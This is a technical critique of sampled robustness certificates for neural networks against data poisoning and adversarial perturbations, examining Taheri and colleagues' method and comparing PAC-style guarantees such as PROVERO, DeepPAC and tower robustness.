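In the main results, the certified radius is between 76% and 93% of the empirical one. Taheri and colleagues attribute this tightness to how smoothly accuracy falls as perturbations grow. A smooth fall helps the barrier generalise to new runs, whereas fluctuations make safe and unsafe models harder to separate. They add that stronger architectures tend to degrade more smoothly, so certificates are sometimes tighter in hard settings such as ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

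The main table shows the opposite pattern. The certified radii of the two ResNets are 76% to 85% of the empirical ones, compared with 89% to 93% for the CNN and the MLP. However, both ResNet rows use the $\ell_2$ norm and the other two use $\ell_\infty$, so the architecture may not be the cause.

The gap between the two radii can be small because accuracy degrades smoothly, which doesn't show that either radius is close to the true one. Suppose average accuracy starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point for every 0.01 of perturbation, while individual runs vary by up to one point either way. If the required accuracy is 85%, the average reaches it at 0.10, but unsafe runs can occur from 0.09 and safe ones up to 0.11. The largest perturbation with a safe run is about 0.11, and a search that moves down until it finds no unsafe runs stops near 0.09. If runs varied by only a fifth of a point,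 the two radii would be about 0.102 and 0.098.

Now suppose a stronger attack does the same damage with half the perturbation. With the original variation, the two radii become about 0.055 and 0.045. The gap between the radii is still small under both attacks, but the radius of 0.09 obtained with the weaker attack is twice the 0.045 that the stronger attack allows.

The algorithm also accounts for some of the closeness between the certified and empirical radii, because its search starts at the empirical radius and a barrier can pass its check without distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. A small gap therefore mostly means that the search ended soon after it began. Both radii come from the same kind of attack, and both can be too high.

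### The cost of repeated training

Taheri and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of the method's generality is the computation it requires. Each of their 20 certificates required between 1,700 and 7,500 training runs, including those for both the barrier and the check. The total is 85,200 runs, or fewer if some configurations shared runs.

The reported run times are surprisingly short, totaling less than 19 hours, or about 0.8 seconds per run. The MNIST CNN took 53 minutes on a MacBook Pro, or 0.55 seconds for each of its 5,800 runs. The ResNet on SVHN took 84 minutes on four NVIDIA H100 processors, or 1.4 seconds per run.

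By a rough count, 0.55 seconds is too little for a complete MNIST run. The settings table lists 40 steps for the PGD attack, which changes all 60,000 training images. Each step requires a gradient for every image, so poisoning the dataset takes 40 passes through it, and training adds at least one more. The network has about 1.2 million parameters. Even if each were used in only one multiplication and one addition per image in the forward direction, the run would require over 20 trillion operations per second, which is more than the laptop can do. The actual number is higher because convolutional layers use each weight many times per image.

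The run times are therefore too short for 5,800 complete runs, each with its own 40-step attack on the full training set. Taheri and colleagues link the run times to the repeated training but give no breakdown. They may have trained on a subset of the images, or computed a perturbation once and rescaled it to different sizes. The choice affects the guarantee as well as the run time, because if many runs share one perturbation pattern, they are not independent scenarios, and the true $\varepsilon$ could be much larger than reported.

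The parameter vectors also take up a lot of storage. At the usual four bytes per parameter, one vector for ResNet18 takes up 44 megabytes. The initial and final vectors of the 3,700 SVHN runs come to about 326 gigabytes, more than the machine's 128 gigabytes of main memory. The barrier can also be larger than the model it certifies. With 64 neurons in its first layer, it would have about 700 million weights in that layer alone.

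For a model that takes one day to train on one machine, the cost of training dominates everything else:

| Procedure | Training runs | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers as the MNIST CNN | 5,800 | 15.9 years | 58 days |
| 1,000 runs for the barrier, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 1,917 | 5.2 years | 19 days |
| Direct test, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 917 | 2.5 years | 9 days |

These figures assume 99.99% confidence and a single candidate radius. The runs are independent, so using more machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. If each run cost \$10,000, the 1,917 runs would cost about \$19 million.

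A search over several radii can take far more runs if the tester draws new scenarios for every candidate. With the 30 candidates in the SVHN ResNet's search, the checks alone would take 21,000 runs, or more than 57 years on one machine at one day per run. Reusing the same scenarios and correcting $\varepsilon$ takes much less time.

A team that can do only 30 runs gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.26 from the direct test, even if every run succeeds. Accepting 95% confidence instead of 99.99% lowers $\varepsilon$ to 0.095. Thirty runs could still reveal a recipe that often fails, but they would not support a claim that failures are rare.

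A certificate doesn't carry over to another architecture, so a developer can't save money by certifying a small model and using its radius for a large one. It is more promising to certify only fine-tuning, the short final stage in which a developer adapts a trained model to a task. Each scenario would then start from the same known parameter vector and repeat only that stage. If that took ten minutes, 917 direct tests would take a little over six days on one machine. The certificate would cover poisoning of the fine-tuning data, but not of the much larger dataset used in earlier training.

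Knowing the model can also reduce the number of training runs. Some defences split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so that one corrupted example can affect only one vote. A black-box certificate must be computed on the assumption that a single corrupted example is enough to change that vote. A 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning presents EnsembleCert, a method for attacks that change training labels. On CIFAR-10 it certified up to 26.5% more label changes in the median than the existing black-box approach, with 100 times fewer parts and therefore fewer models to train. Taheri and colleagues do not consider label changes, so the saving would not transfer directly to their problem.

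## What it means not to know the attack or the corrupted fraction

Taheri and colleagues write that their method requires "no prior knowledge of the attack or contamination level", where the contamination level is the corrupted fraction $\rho$. They add in the appendix that the certifier needs no access to the attack's strategy or trigger. Taheri and Zamani keep the claim about the attack strategy in their ICML abstract but don't mention the contamination level. They call the certificates "model- and attack-agnostic" on their talk slides.

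### Three readings of "attack-agnostic"

The term can mean any of the following:

- The formula for the guarantee has no term for the attack.
- The certifier can run the attack as a black box, without examining how it works.
- The guarantee holds against attacks that the certifier never ran.

Most people who ask for a certificate want protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues for certificates because a future attack can always break a defence supported only by tests. Singla and Feizi (2019) use "attack-agnostic" in this strong sense in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. They compute a lower bound on the distance from an input to the model's decision boundary, and no perturbation smaller than that bound can change the class, whichever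 algorithm produced it. Taheri and colleagues apply the same standard to other work, objecting that tests with specific attack algorithms give no formal guarantee over all permitted perturbations.

### What the theorem and its proof cover

The sample-size formula is attack-agnostic, because both the formula and the proof would stay the same if a tester replaced PGD with another attack.

The certifier can also treat the attack as a black box. The procedure needs only a program that takes a clean dataset and a perturbation size and returns a poisoned dataset. This is useful when the corruption isn't hostile. Suppose a faulty camera distorts images in a way that nobody understands but that stays the same over time. A tester who collects 1,800 independent datasets from the camera, and whose models all train safely on them, can bound the chance of failure on the next dataset.

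The guarantee doesn't extend to attacks that the certifier never ran. The bound in the proof applies only to random pairs of a parameter vector and a perturbation, although the theorem is stated for "all poisoning perturbations" up to the certified radius. The chance-constrained program in the main text is slightly stricter, because it requires a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ at every parameter vector, whereas the proof averages over the vectors too. But the perturbation is random in both versions, so neither covers every perturbation. Kong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own sampled guarantee, writing that their theorem doesn't rule out a set of states where the conditions fail, and that their safety probability follows only if the conditions hold there as well.

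The scenarios came from a few known attacks. Of the 13 poisoning configurations, eight use PGD, three use Bullseye Polytope and two use a backdoor attack. For evasion, the text mentions PGD and AutoAttack, but the table of settings lists AutoAttack four times, a backdoor attack three times and PGD not at all. Each configuration uses a single attack, so its certificate concerns that attack. No two configurations differ only in the attack, and Taheri and colleagues don't report testing a radius certified with one attack against another. Their experiments therefore don't show how well a radius holds under a different attack.

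### A boundary that random perturbations miss

A linear classifier shows how far a sampled radius can be from the true one. Suppose an input with 784 pixel values, as in MNIST, lies at a distance of $r/2$ from the decision boundary, so its robust radius is $r/2$. A tester tries perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of exactly $r$ in uniformly random directions.

Let $u$ be the random direction, a point on the unit sphere, and let $u_1$ be its component towards the boundary. The perturbation $r\,u$ crosses the boundary only if $u_1 > 1/2$. The share of directions with this property equals the share of the unit ball that lies in the cone they form. This cone fits inside a smaller ball centred halfway along the unit vector that points at the boundary. For any direction in the cone, the squared distance between $u$ and that centre is

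$$1 - u_1 + \tfrac14 \;\le\; \tfrac34,$$

so the smaller ball needs a radius of only $\sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.866$. Volume grows with the 784th power of the radius, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}(u_1 > 1/2) \;\le\; 0.866^{784} \approx 10^{-49}.$$

The chance that even one of 1,800 random perturbations crosses the boundary is below $10^{-45}$. The tester sees no failures and certifies the radius $r$ with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 and 99.99% confidence. The bound on the violation probability is correct and extremely conservative. But an attacker who moves the input straight towards the boundary succeeds with a perturbation barely more than half the size of the certified radius.

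The gap can be wider than a factor of two. A random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a typical component along it of $1/\sqrt{784} = 1/28$. So there is still an even chance that all 1,800 perturbations pass when $r$ is about eight times the distance to the boundary. For the 3,072 colour values of an SVHN or CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 16.

In poisoning, random perturbations can also cancel out across the dataset. In the one-parameter model, training pulls a threshold towards the mean of the inputs, and shifting every input up by 0.2 makes every final model unsafe. If the tester instead shifts each of 60,000 inputs by 0.2, up or down at random, the mean moves by only about $0.2/\sqrt{60{,}000} \approx 0.0008$, and every model is safe. Both attacks have size 0.2 in the norm that Taheri and colleagues use.

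Taheri and colleagues sampled attack algorithms, not random noise, which makes their evidence much stronger. The gradient of a linear classifier is perpendicular to the boundary, so PGD would have found the failure in the first example at once. However, the strength of the evidence now depends on the strength of the attack, which $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure. A weak attack and a strong one give the same $\varepsilon$ for the same number of clean runs. For a whole training process, there is no exact solver to show how close an attack comes to the worst possible poisoning.

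### Filling the gaps between samples

A tester might try to cover every perturbation by taking more samples and using a limit on how fast the model's behaviour can change. Let $F$ be a score that is positive exactly when a perturbation is harmless, and suppose it has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $F = m > 0$ at a sampled perturbation, every perturbation less than $m/L$ away is also harmless. Enough such samples could cover the whole ball of permitted perturbations and give a worst-case guarantee.

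The number of samples makes this impossible in high dimensions. In the linear example, take $F$ to be the remaining distance to the boundary, so that $L = 1$. A typical random perturbation leaves $F$ at about $r/2$ and therefore clears a ball of radius $r/2$. If $k$ such balls are to cover a ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, their total volume must be at least as large:

$$k \left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^{n} \ge r^{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge 2^{n}.$$

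For 784 dimensions this is about $10^{236}$. Even if each sample cleared a ball of radius $0.9\,r$, the tester would need about $10^{36}$ samples. In this example the cover could never be complete, because no harmless sample can clear the region beyond the boundary, but the tester would run out of time before discovering this.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) connects $\varepsilon$ to the worst case more generally. It uses a function $h$ such that if a condition fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, no scenario violates it by more than $h(\varepsilon)$. Any solution of the chance-constrained program then also solves a robust program whose constraints are looser by $h(\varepsilon)$. The program for the margin $\eta$ in Taheri and colleagues minimises a maximum, and in such problems loosening the constraints by some amount moves the optimum by exactly that amount.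 A sampled margin below $-h(\varepsilon)$ would therefore extend the sampled guarantee to every permitted perturbation, at the same confidence.

For uniform samples from a ball of radius $r$ and a condition with Lipschitz constant $L$, one can work out such a function. Suppose the worst perturbation breaks the condition by $\gamma$. The condition then fails everywhere within a distance of $\gamma/L$. Some of that region may lie outside the permitted ball, but a ball of radius $\gamma/(2L)$ always fits inside both. The violation probability is therefore at least the share of the volume that this smaller ball takes up:

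$$\varepsilon \ge \left(\frac{\gamma}{2Lr}\right)^{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(\varepsilon) = 2Lr\,\varepsilon^{1/n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, $h(\varepsilon)$ is $0.14\,Lr$ in two dimensions but $1.99\,Lr$ in 784. The second value is nearly useless, because a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't vary by more than $2Lr$ across the ball anyway. The table shows what it would take to reduce $h(\varepsilon)$ to $0.1\,Lr$.

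| Dimensions | $\varepsilon$ needed | Clean samples needed at $\beta = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | 3,680 |
| 5 | $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 29 million |
| 10 | $9.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | 94 trillion |
| 784 | about $10^{-1020}$ | about $10^{1021}$ |

A better calculation couldn't avoid the exponential growth, because a violation of $0.1\,Lr$ can be confined to a ball with a tenth of the full radius, which a random sample hits with probability $0.1^n$. A single MNIST image has 784 dimensions, and a perturbation of the whole training set has about 47 million.

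The growth is already visible in small systems. For one family of test systems, the number of cells that Kong and colleagues needed for their guarantee over the whole space rose from 607 in two dimensions to 7,319 in three, 61,228 in four and 342,208 in five. They also point out that the number of samples needed by some earlier sampling methods for certificates, including one from a 2023 paper that Zamani co-wrote, grows exponentially with the dimension.

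### From one attack to another

The guarantee concerns the attack that the tester sampled. Let $P$ be the distribution of scenarios under that attack, $Q$ the distribution under a new attack, and $V$ the set of scenarios that violate the condition. The certificate establishes with confidence $1-\beta$ that $P(V) \le \varepsilon$. What this implies about $Q(V)$ depends on how $Q$ relates to $P$.

One measure of the difference is the total variation $\Lambda$, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any single event. Applying it to the event $V$ gives

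$$Q(V) \le P(V) + \Lambda \le \varepsilon + \Lambda.$$

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains the same result for another kind of sampled guarantee, where shifting the distribution by a total variation of $\Lambda$ adds exactly $\Lambda$ to the permitted error. Suppose an attacker uses the sampled attack in 95% of cases and an unknown one in the rest. Then $\Lambda$ is at most 0.05, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 rises to at most 0.055.

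For two separate attack algorithms, however, $\Lambda$ is usually close to 1. If they never produce exactly the same poisoned dataset, $\Lambda$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the datasets differ only slightly. The real failure rates may be much closer than $\Lambda$ suggests, but the tester has to run the new attack to find out.

A second approach compares densities. Suppose no scenario is more than $M$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Writing $p$ and $q$ for the two densities,

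$$Q(V) = \int_V q \;\le\; M \int_V p = M\,P(V) \le M\varepsilon.$$

This describes the earlier example in which a tester draws two perturbation sizes and keeps the larger. The density at most doubles, and the violation probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19, just within the limit of 0.2.

The density bound matters for the perturbation size, because an attacker has little reason to use less than the full budget. Suppose the tester spreads 1,800 perturbation sizes evenly between zero and the certified radius, and the attacker always picks from the top tenth of that range. Then $M$ is 10 and the bound rises from 0.0051 to 0.051. If the attacker always uses the full radius, no finite $M$ exists. A tester can avoid this problem by drawing all the perturbations at the full radius, provided that smaller ones aren't more harmful.

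Changes of direction weaken the guarantee far more. In the linear example, an attacker who picks a random direction within 60 degrees of the shortest path to the boundary is choosing from at most about $10^{-49}$ of all directions. Some scenarios then become at least $10^{48}$ times as likely as before, so $M\varepsilon$ is meaningless.

The best case is an attack that was already part of the sample. Suppose the tester picks one of five attacks at random in each scenario, with equal probability, and let $v_1, \dots, v_5$ be their violation probabilities. The overall violation probability is the average of the five, so

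$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5 \le 5\varepsilon.$$

Each attack therefore fails the condition with probability at most $5\varepsilon$, or 0.026 for 1,800 scenarios. The bound applies to the sum of the five probabilities, so it also covers an attacker who can try all five attacks on the same training run and keep whichever works.

Alternatively, the tester could run all five attacks in every scenario and count a failure if any of them succeeds. With 1,800 scenarios, this takes 9,000 training runs and gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0051 against the best of the five. Using the 9,000 runs on randomly chosen attacks gives an overall $\varepsilon$ of 0.00102, and five times that is again 0.0051. The two designs are equally good, and neither bounds the failure rate for a sixth attack.

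### An attacker who adapts

The bounds with $\Lambda$ and $M$ assume that $Q$ stays near $P$. An adaptive attacker chooses $Q$ after studying the model, the training code and perhaps the certificate, and looks for scenarios in $V$. If the attacker always finds one, $Q(V) = 1$ while $P(V) \le \varepsilon$. The total variation is then at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the density ratio is at least $1/\varepsilon$. Both $\varepsilon + \Lambda$ and $M\varepsilon$ are therefore at least 1, so neither bound rules out any failure rate. No valid upper bound on $Q(V)$ could be lower than 1, because the model fails every time.

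A poisoning attacker controls the data but usually not the random initialisation, so a successful dataset has to ruin the model from most starting points. Such a dataset may not be hard to find. Suppose one in a thousand of the tester's poisoned datasets ruins the model whatever the initialisation, and the rest are harmless. The model then survives all 1,800 test runs with a probability of about 17%, so a certificate is quite possible, and its bound of 0.0051 is true. An attacker with the same software who draws poisoned datasets until one works needs 1,000 training runs on average, fewer than the 5,800 the tester used for the MNIST network. A guided search would probably be faster.

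Taheri and colleagues criticise existing defences for remaining vulnerable to adaptive attackers. Their exact barrier would meet this objection, but their sampled check does not.

Some attackers also adapt during training. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes learning as a process in which the current parameters depend on all earlier ones and on the data received so far. The attacker makes a series of decisions, each meant to make the model less accurate. Taheri and colleagues keep the poisoned dataset fixed during each run, so their sample contains no adaptive attackers.

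A certifier can use sampling and still protect against adaptive attackers if it samples something the attacker can't influence. In randomised smoothing, the certifier adds random noise to the input and observes how the classifier's answers vary. According to AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), the resulting guarantee covers any input within the certified radius, but it holds only with high probability because it rests on samples. Blohm and colleagues search for perturbations instead of sampling them, but a search by attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure.

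The robust invariant sets in Wu and colleagues' work on infinite-time safety need no distribution. They depend only on the known update map and the range of possible disturbances, so they also protect against disturbances an adversary chooses.

### The corrupted fraction

A worst-case certificate for a corrupted fraction of $\rho = 1$ also covers every smaller fraction, so its user doesn't need to know how many training points are corrupt. The norm limits only the largest change to any one point, and a change of zero is within that limit. An attacker who may change every point can therefore leave any of them unchanged, so the attacks permitted at $\rho = 1$ include all attacks at smaller fractions.

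A sampled certificate lacks this property. The detailed algorithm takes $\rho$ as an input and creates training sets with that fraction of poisoned points. Each poisoning configuration in the experiments uses a single value of $\rho$, from 0.1 to 1.

In their appendix, Taheri and colleagues grant that the highest of these fractions are rare in practice. They use them to test the method under severe conditions and to draw a contrast with earlier work, which fixes the fraction and certifies how many points an attacker may change. In their own method, they write, the fraction "does not appear in the certificate itself". It is indeed absent from the formula, but it helps determine the scenario distribution, just as the attack does.

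Random perturbations of every point almost never look like an attack on a few points. Suppose the tester perturbs each of the 60,000 MNIST images at random within a ball of radius $\delta$. The result resembles an attack on a tenth of the images only if the other 54,000 perturbations are all close to zero, say smaller than $\delta/10$. The probability of this is $0.1^{784}$ for a single image and about $10^{-42{,}000{,}000}$ for all 54,000.

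Sampling only at $\rho = 1$ would still be a sensible stress test if corrupting more points always did at least as much damage. This is true of the best possible attacker but not of every attack algorithm. Consider a classifier that computes the mean of each class in the training data and assigns an input to the class with the nearer mean. Let all examples of class A lie at $(0, 0)$ and all examples of class B at $(1, 0)$, with equally many of each. An attack adds 1.2 to the second feature:

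- If it changes every training point, the means move to $(0, 1.2)$ and $(1, 1.2)$. Clean test points keep their correct classes, and accuracy is 100%.
- If it changes only class B, the means are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1.2)$. A clean test point at $(1, 0)$ is now 1 away from the mean of class A and 1.2 away from that of class B. The classifier gets all of class B wrong, and accuracy falls to 50%.

A tester who samples the first attack at $\rho = 1$ can certify a radius of 1.2, although the same change to half of the points ruins the model.

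Sampling at a small fraction can be just as misleading. In the one-parameter model, an attacker who shifts a share $\rho$ of the inputs by $\delta$ moves their mean by $\rho\delta$. The model tolerates a mean shift of about 0.107, so the robust radius is $0.107/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$ the radius is 1.07, if shifted inputs may leave the range from 0 to 1. A tester who samples only at that fraction could certify a radius of 1, more than nine times what the model withstands when the attacker shifts every input.

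In the poisoning experiments, the fraction and the attack also vary together. The PGD configurations all corrupt at least 80% of the training points, and the others all corrupt at most 30%. The radius of 0.23 for the SVHN MLP comes from a backdoor attack on 10% of the images and provides no bound for an attack on 20%.

### Drawing the fraction at random

A tester who doesn't know the corrupted fraction $\rho$ could draw it uniformly between 0 and 1 in each scenario. If all $N$ runs succeed, the violation probability for a fraction drawn this way is at most the usual $\varepsilon$. If an attacker's fraction is instead uniform over an interval of width 0.1, such as 0.2 to 0.3, the density bound gives a violation probability of at most $10\varepsilon$, or 0.051 with 1,800 runs.

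For one exact fraction the density bound gives nothing, but a further assumption can help. Suppose the violation probability $v(\rho)$ never falls as $\rho$ rises. Then $v(\rho)$ is at most the average over all fractions from $\rho$ to 1, and so

$$v(\rho) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

This gives 0.010 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.051 at $\rho = 0.9$. If the assumption is safe, the tester gets a better bound by running every scenario at $\rho = 1$, which gives 0.0051 for all fractions. Random fractions are worth the extra runs when the assumption is in doubt, as with the nearest-mean classifier. The tester could also choose from ten fixed fractions with equal probability and obtain a bound of $10\varepsilon$ for each one without assuming anything about how the damage changes between them.

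Even if the fraction is known, the points that the attacker corrupts may not be. Taheri and colleagues say that their framework doesn't need their indices because the order of the data is irrelevant. A worst-case certificate would cover every choice of points. But there are more than $10^{8000}$ ways to pick 6,000 images out of 60,000, and an attacker would look for the most influential ones. If the tester picks them at random, the bound applies only to random picks.

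### Changes that the radius does not measure

The guarantee would not cover some attacks even if the certifier had an exact barrier. Taheri and colleagues consider only changes to the features of existing points, so they exclude attackers who change labels, insert points or delete them. They leave to future work any changes that an $\ell_p$ norm doesn't describe.

These omissions can matter even at a radius of zero. In the one-parameter model, suppose an attacker deletes the lowest 22% of the training inputs. The rest lie between 0.22 and 1, and their mean is 0.61 instead of 0.5. A threshold that starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.603 after 20 steps, which is unsafe. None of the remaining inputs has changed, so the perturbation has size zero. If the attacker instead adds 28% more inputs, all with the value 1, the result is almost the same.

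Other certificates have a wider scope. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* covers manipulated labels as well as inputs, including changes of unlimited size.

The sampling formula would also work for other kinds of corruption. A tester could flip 5% of the labels at random in every scenario, or delete a random tenth of the points, and the number of clean runs would give the same $\varepsilon$ as before. The bound would apply to random flips or deletions of that extent. An $\ell_p$ radius couldn't express this, so the tester would have to report the share of labels flipped or points deleted.

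## Other sampled guarantees for a fixed model

Taheri and colleagues have to sample whole training runs. A trained model's parameters are fixed, so a tester can sample inputs instead, and each trial takes a fraction of a second. The available guarantees differ in what the tester samples at random and in what the guarantee covers in the worst case. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) similarly distinguishes random changes to the input from changes designed to fool the model. Most of the methods below combine the two.

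### Random perturbations of one input

The simplest guarantee concerns a single input and a ball of radius $r$ around it. A model is PAC robust in this ball if, with confidence $1-\beta$, a random perturbation from a stated distribution leaves the predicted class unchanged with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, 688 trials with no change of class are enough to establish this, by the basic sample-size formula.

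The resulting radius can be far larger than the robust radius in the $\ell_\infty$ norm too, as with the random directions in the earlier linear example. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives all 784 pixels of an MNIST image the same weight. An attacker who moves every pixel by $r$ in the harmful direction changes the sum of the pixels by $784\,r$. If a tester instead draws each pixel's change uniformly between $-r$ and $r$, the change in the sum has a standard deviation of $r\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16.2\,r$, and only one draw in a hundred moves the sum by more than $37.6\,r$ in the harmful direction. The largest PAC robust radius with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is therefore about 21 times the robust radius. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a classifier with a robust radius of 5 would be PAC robust at 104.

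*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) ran PROVERO, a tool that tests for PAC robustness, on 12 MNIST networks with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. In most cases PROVERO returned a radius above 100 out of 255, even though PGD had found a smaller perturbation that changed the class. The PAC statement can still be true, because such perturbations may be rare among random ones.

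### A simple model with a margin

PROVERO only uses the predicted class of each sample. Li and colleagues also use the network's scores. For each rival class, let $s(x)$ be that class's score minus the score of the original class, so the prediction stays the same as long as $s(x)$ is negative for every rival. Their tool, DeepPAC, approximates each $s$ by an affine function $a$, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels. It chooses the weights to make the margin $\lambda$ as small as possible, subject to

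$$|a(x_i) - s(x_i)| \le \lambda \quad \text{for all sampled } x_i \text{ in the ball.}$$

This is a convex scenario program. With enough samples, $a$ is within $\lambda$ of $s$ for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random perturbations, with confidence $1-\beta$. The network is PAC-model robust if $a(x) + \lambda < 0$ also holds for every rival class and every $x$ in the ball. Checking this condition takes no sampling, because an affine function on an $\ell_\infty$ ball is largest where each pixel with a positive weight goes up by $r$ and every other pixel goes down by $r$.

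In one of their examples, a small network has two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and two classes. From 2,182 samples, Li and colleagues obtain

$$a(x) = -22.41 + 2.80\,x_1 - 9.10\,x_2, \qquad \lambda = 9.82.$$

The maximum of $a$ is $-10.51$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. Adding the margin gives $-0.69$, so the network is PAC-model robust over the whole square. For the linear classifier with equal weights, the fit would be exact, and the method would return the robust radius instead of one 21 times too large.

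The worst-case check applies to the affine model, not to the network. Li and colleagues prove that PAC-model robustness implies PAC robustness, but neither rules out a rare harmful perturbation. For example, a network could be exactly affine except in a cube in one corner of the ball, half as wide as the ball, where it predicts the wrong class. In 784 dimensions this cube makes up $2^{-784}$ of the volume, so the samples miss it and the fit looks perfect. Trusting the radius against an attacker therefore requires assuming that the network is nearly affine around the input. Li and colleagues argue that this holds in small balls because networks are differentiable almost everywhere, but the argument is weaker for large balls.

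The affine model also needs many coefficients. With 784 pixels and nine rival classes, MNIST requires 7,065, plus the margin. Fitting them all together at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes about 1.4 million samples by the bound that Kong and colleagues later used for the last layer of their neural certificates. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the program ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes. Li and colleagues therefore fit each rival class separately and then compute a common margin on fresh samples, as Taheri and colleagues do for their barrier. This last step fits only the margin, so 1,582 samples are enough. To save more computation, DeepPAC first makes a rough fit and then refits only the largest coefficients. With 8,000 samples for the refit, the bound allows it to refit 32 coefficients.

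On MNIST, DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between a worst-case certified radius from the verifier ERAN and the upper limit from PGD. They are therefore much more plausible than PROVERO's, but a radius in that range may still exceed the robust radius. On CIFAR-10, ERAN could hardly verify radii of 4/255 or more, while DeepPAC still gave usable estimates. Li and colleagues also tested DeepPAC on residual networks with up to 58 million parameters. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the radii little or not at all, which they take as a sign that the method tolerates different settings. It also means that the radius depends mainly on how well the affine model fits, which $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure.

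### Random inputs and random neighbours

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose tower robustness to describe a model's overall behaviour. Tower robustness is the probability that the model correctly classifies a random neighbour within distance $r$ of a labelled input drawn from the data distribution. The name comes from the tower law, by which the overall success rate equals the average of the success rates of all the neighbourhoods.

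An average can hide large differences between inputs. A model has a tower robustness of 0.95 if it classifies 95% of the neighbours of every image correctly, but also if it is right on all neighbours of 95% of the images and wrong on all neighbours of the rest.

Mu and Lim defend the average because they consider ruling out every adversarial example too strict a requirement. They also want to avoid the two thresholds in an older measure, the share of inputs for which a statistical test shows that few neighbours are misclassified. Yet they calculate their bounds on tower robustness from that measure. If 90% of inputs pass a test, at a 5% significance level, for having at most 1% misclassified neighbours, the bounds put tower robustness between 0.80 and 0.9995. Direct sampling is much more precise. If a tester draws one neighbour for each of 10,000 fresh inputs and 95% of those neighbours are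 correctly classified, the estimate has a standard error of 0.002.

Mu and Lim recommend exact binomial tests over the approximate Agresti–Coull interval, but their example doesn't support this. In it, two of 30 neighbours are misclassified, and the interval's lower limit for the true misclassified share is 1.5%. They treat this as a case where the approximation wrongly leads to the conclusion that the share is at most 1%, but a lower limit above 1% points to the opposite.

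Tower robustness suits sensor noise or other random disturbances. It does not measure the worst case, although Mu and Lim describe their aim as estimating failure under adversarial perturbations. For example, the linear classifier with equal weights could have a tower robustness of 0.99 at 21 times the radius an attacker needs.

### Random inputs with a search around each

Blohm and colleagues also draw inputs at random, but they search for the worst neighbour instead of drawing one. For each sampled input, a procedure they call an oracle returns the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. The tester also records the model's prediction confidence, a score between 0 and 1 that the network gives its chosen class and that is unrelated to $1-\beta$. Inputs close to a class boundary always have a small radius, so no useful radius can hold for every input. They therefore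 certify that only a small share of the inputs with a prediction confidence of at least $\kappa$ have a radius below $r$.

A user will want to choose $r$ and $\kappa$ after looking at the results, but testing many pairs on one sample makes it more likely that some pair passes by chance. An ε-net solves this problem. For a family of regions, it is a finite set of points with at least one point in every region whose probability is at least $\varepsilon$. If the sample is an ε-net, any region without a sample point has probability below $\varepsilon$, and this holds for all regions in the family at once.

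Each input is reduced to its radius and its prediction confidence, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. With the radius on the horizontal axis, the counterexamples to a pair $(r, \kappa)$ are the points to the left of $r$ and no lower than $\kappa$, which form a quarter-plane. Such quarter-planes can pick out every subset of two points if the point with the larger radius also has the higher prediction confidence. They cannot do this for three points, because any quarter-plane that contains both the point with the largest radius and the point with the lowest prediction confidence also contains the third. If a single point has both properties, any quarter-plane that contains it also contains the other two. The VC dimension $d$ is therefore 2, whatever the size of the images or the network.

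A random sample of size $N$ is an ε-net with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon \ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\,\ln(2N) - \ln\!\left(1-e^{-N\varepsilon/8}\right)\right).$$

Blohm and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.01 and allot half of it to this step, so $\beta$ is 0.005. They need 989,534 samples for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 31,635 for $\varepsilon = 0.0025$. For a single pair $(r, \kappa)$ fixed in advance, the basic formula would require about 53,000 samples at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so allowing any pair to be chosen afterwards takes nearly 19 times as many. The dimension of the images affects only how long the oracle takes, whereas a net over the images would grow with their dimension.

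The other half of the error probability is used to show that confident predictions are common enough. If inputs with a prediction confidence of at least $\kappa$ are at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the data, then the share of those inputs whose radius is too small is below $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, this bound is 1%. For each $\kappa$, the tester can use the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with at least that prediction confidence.

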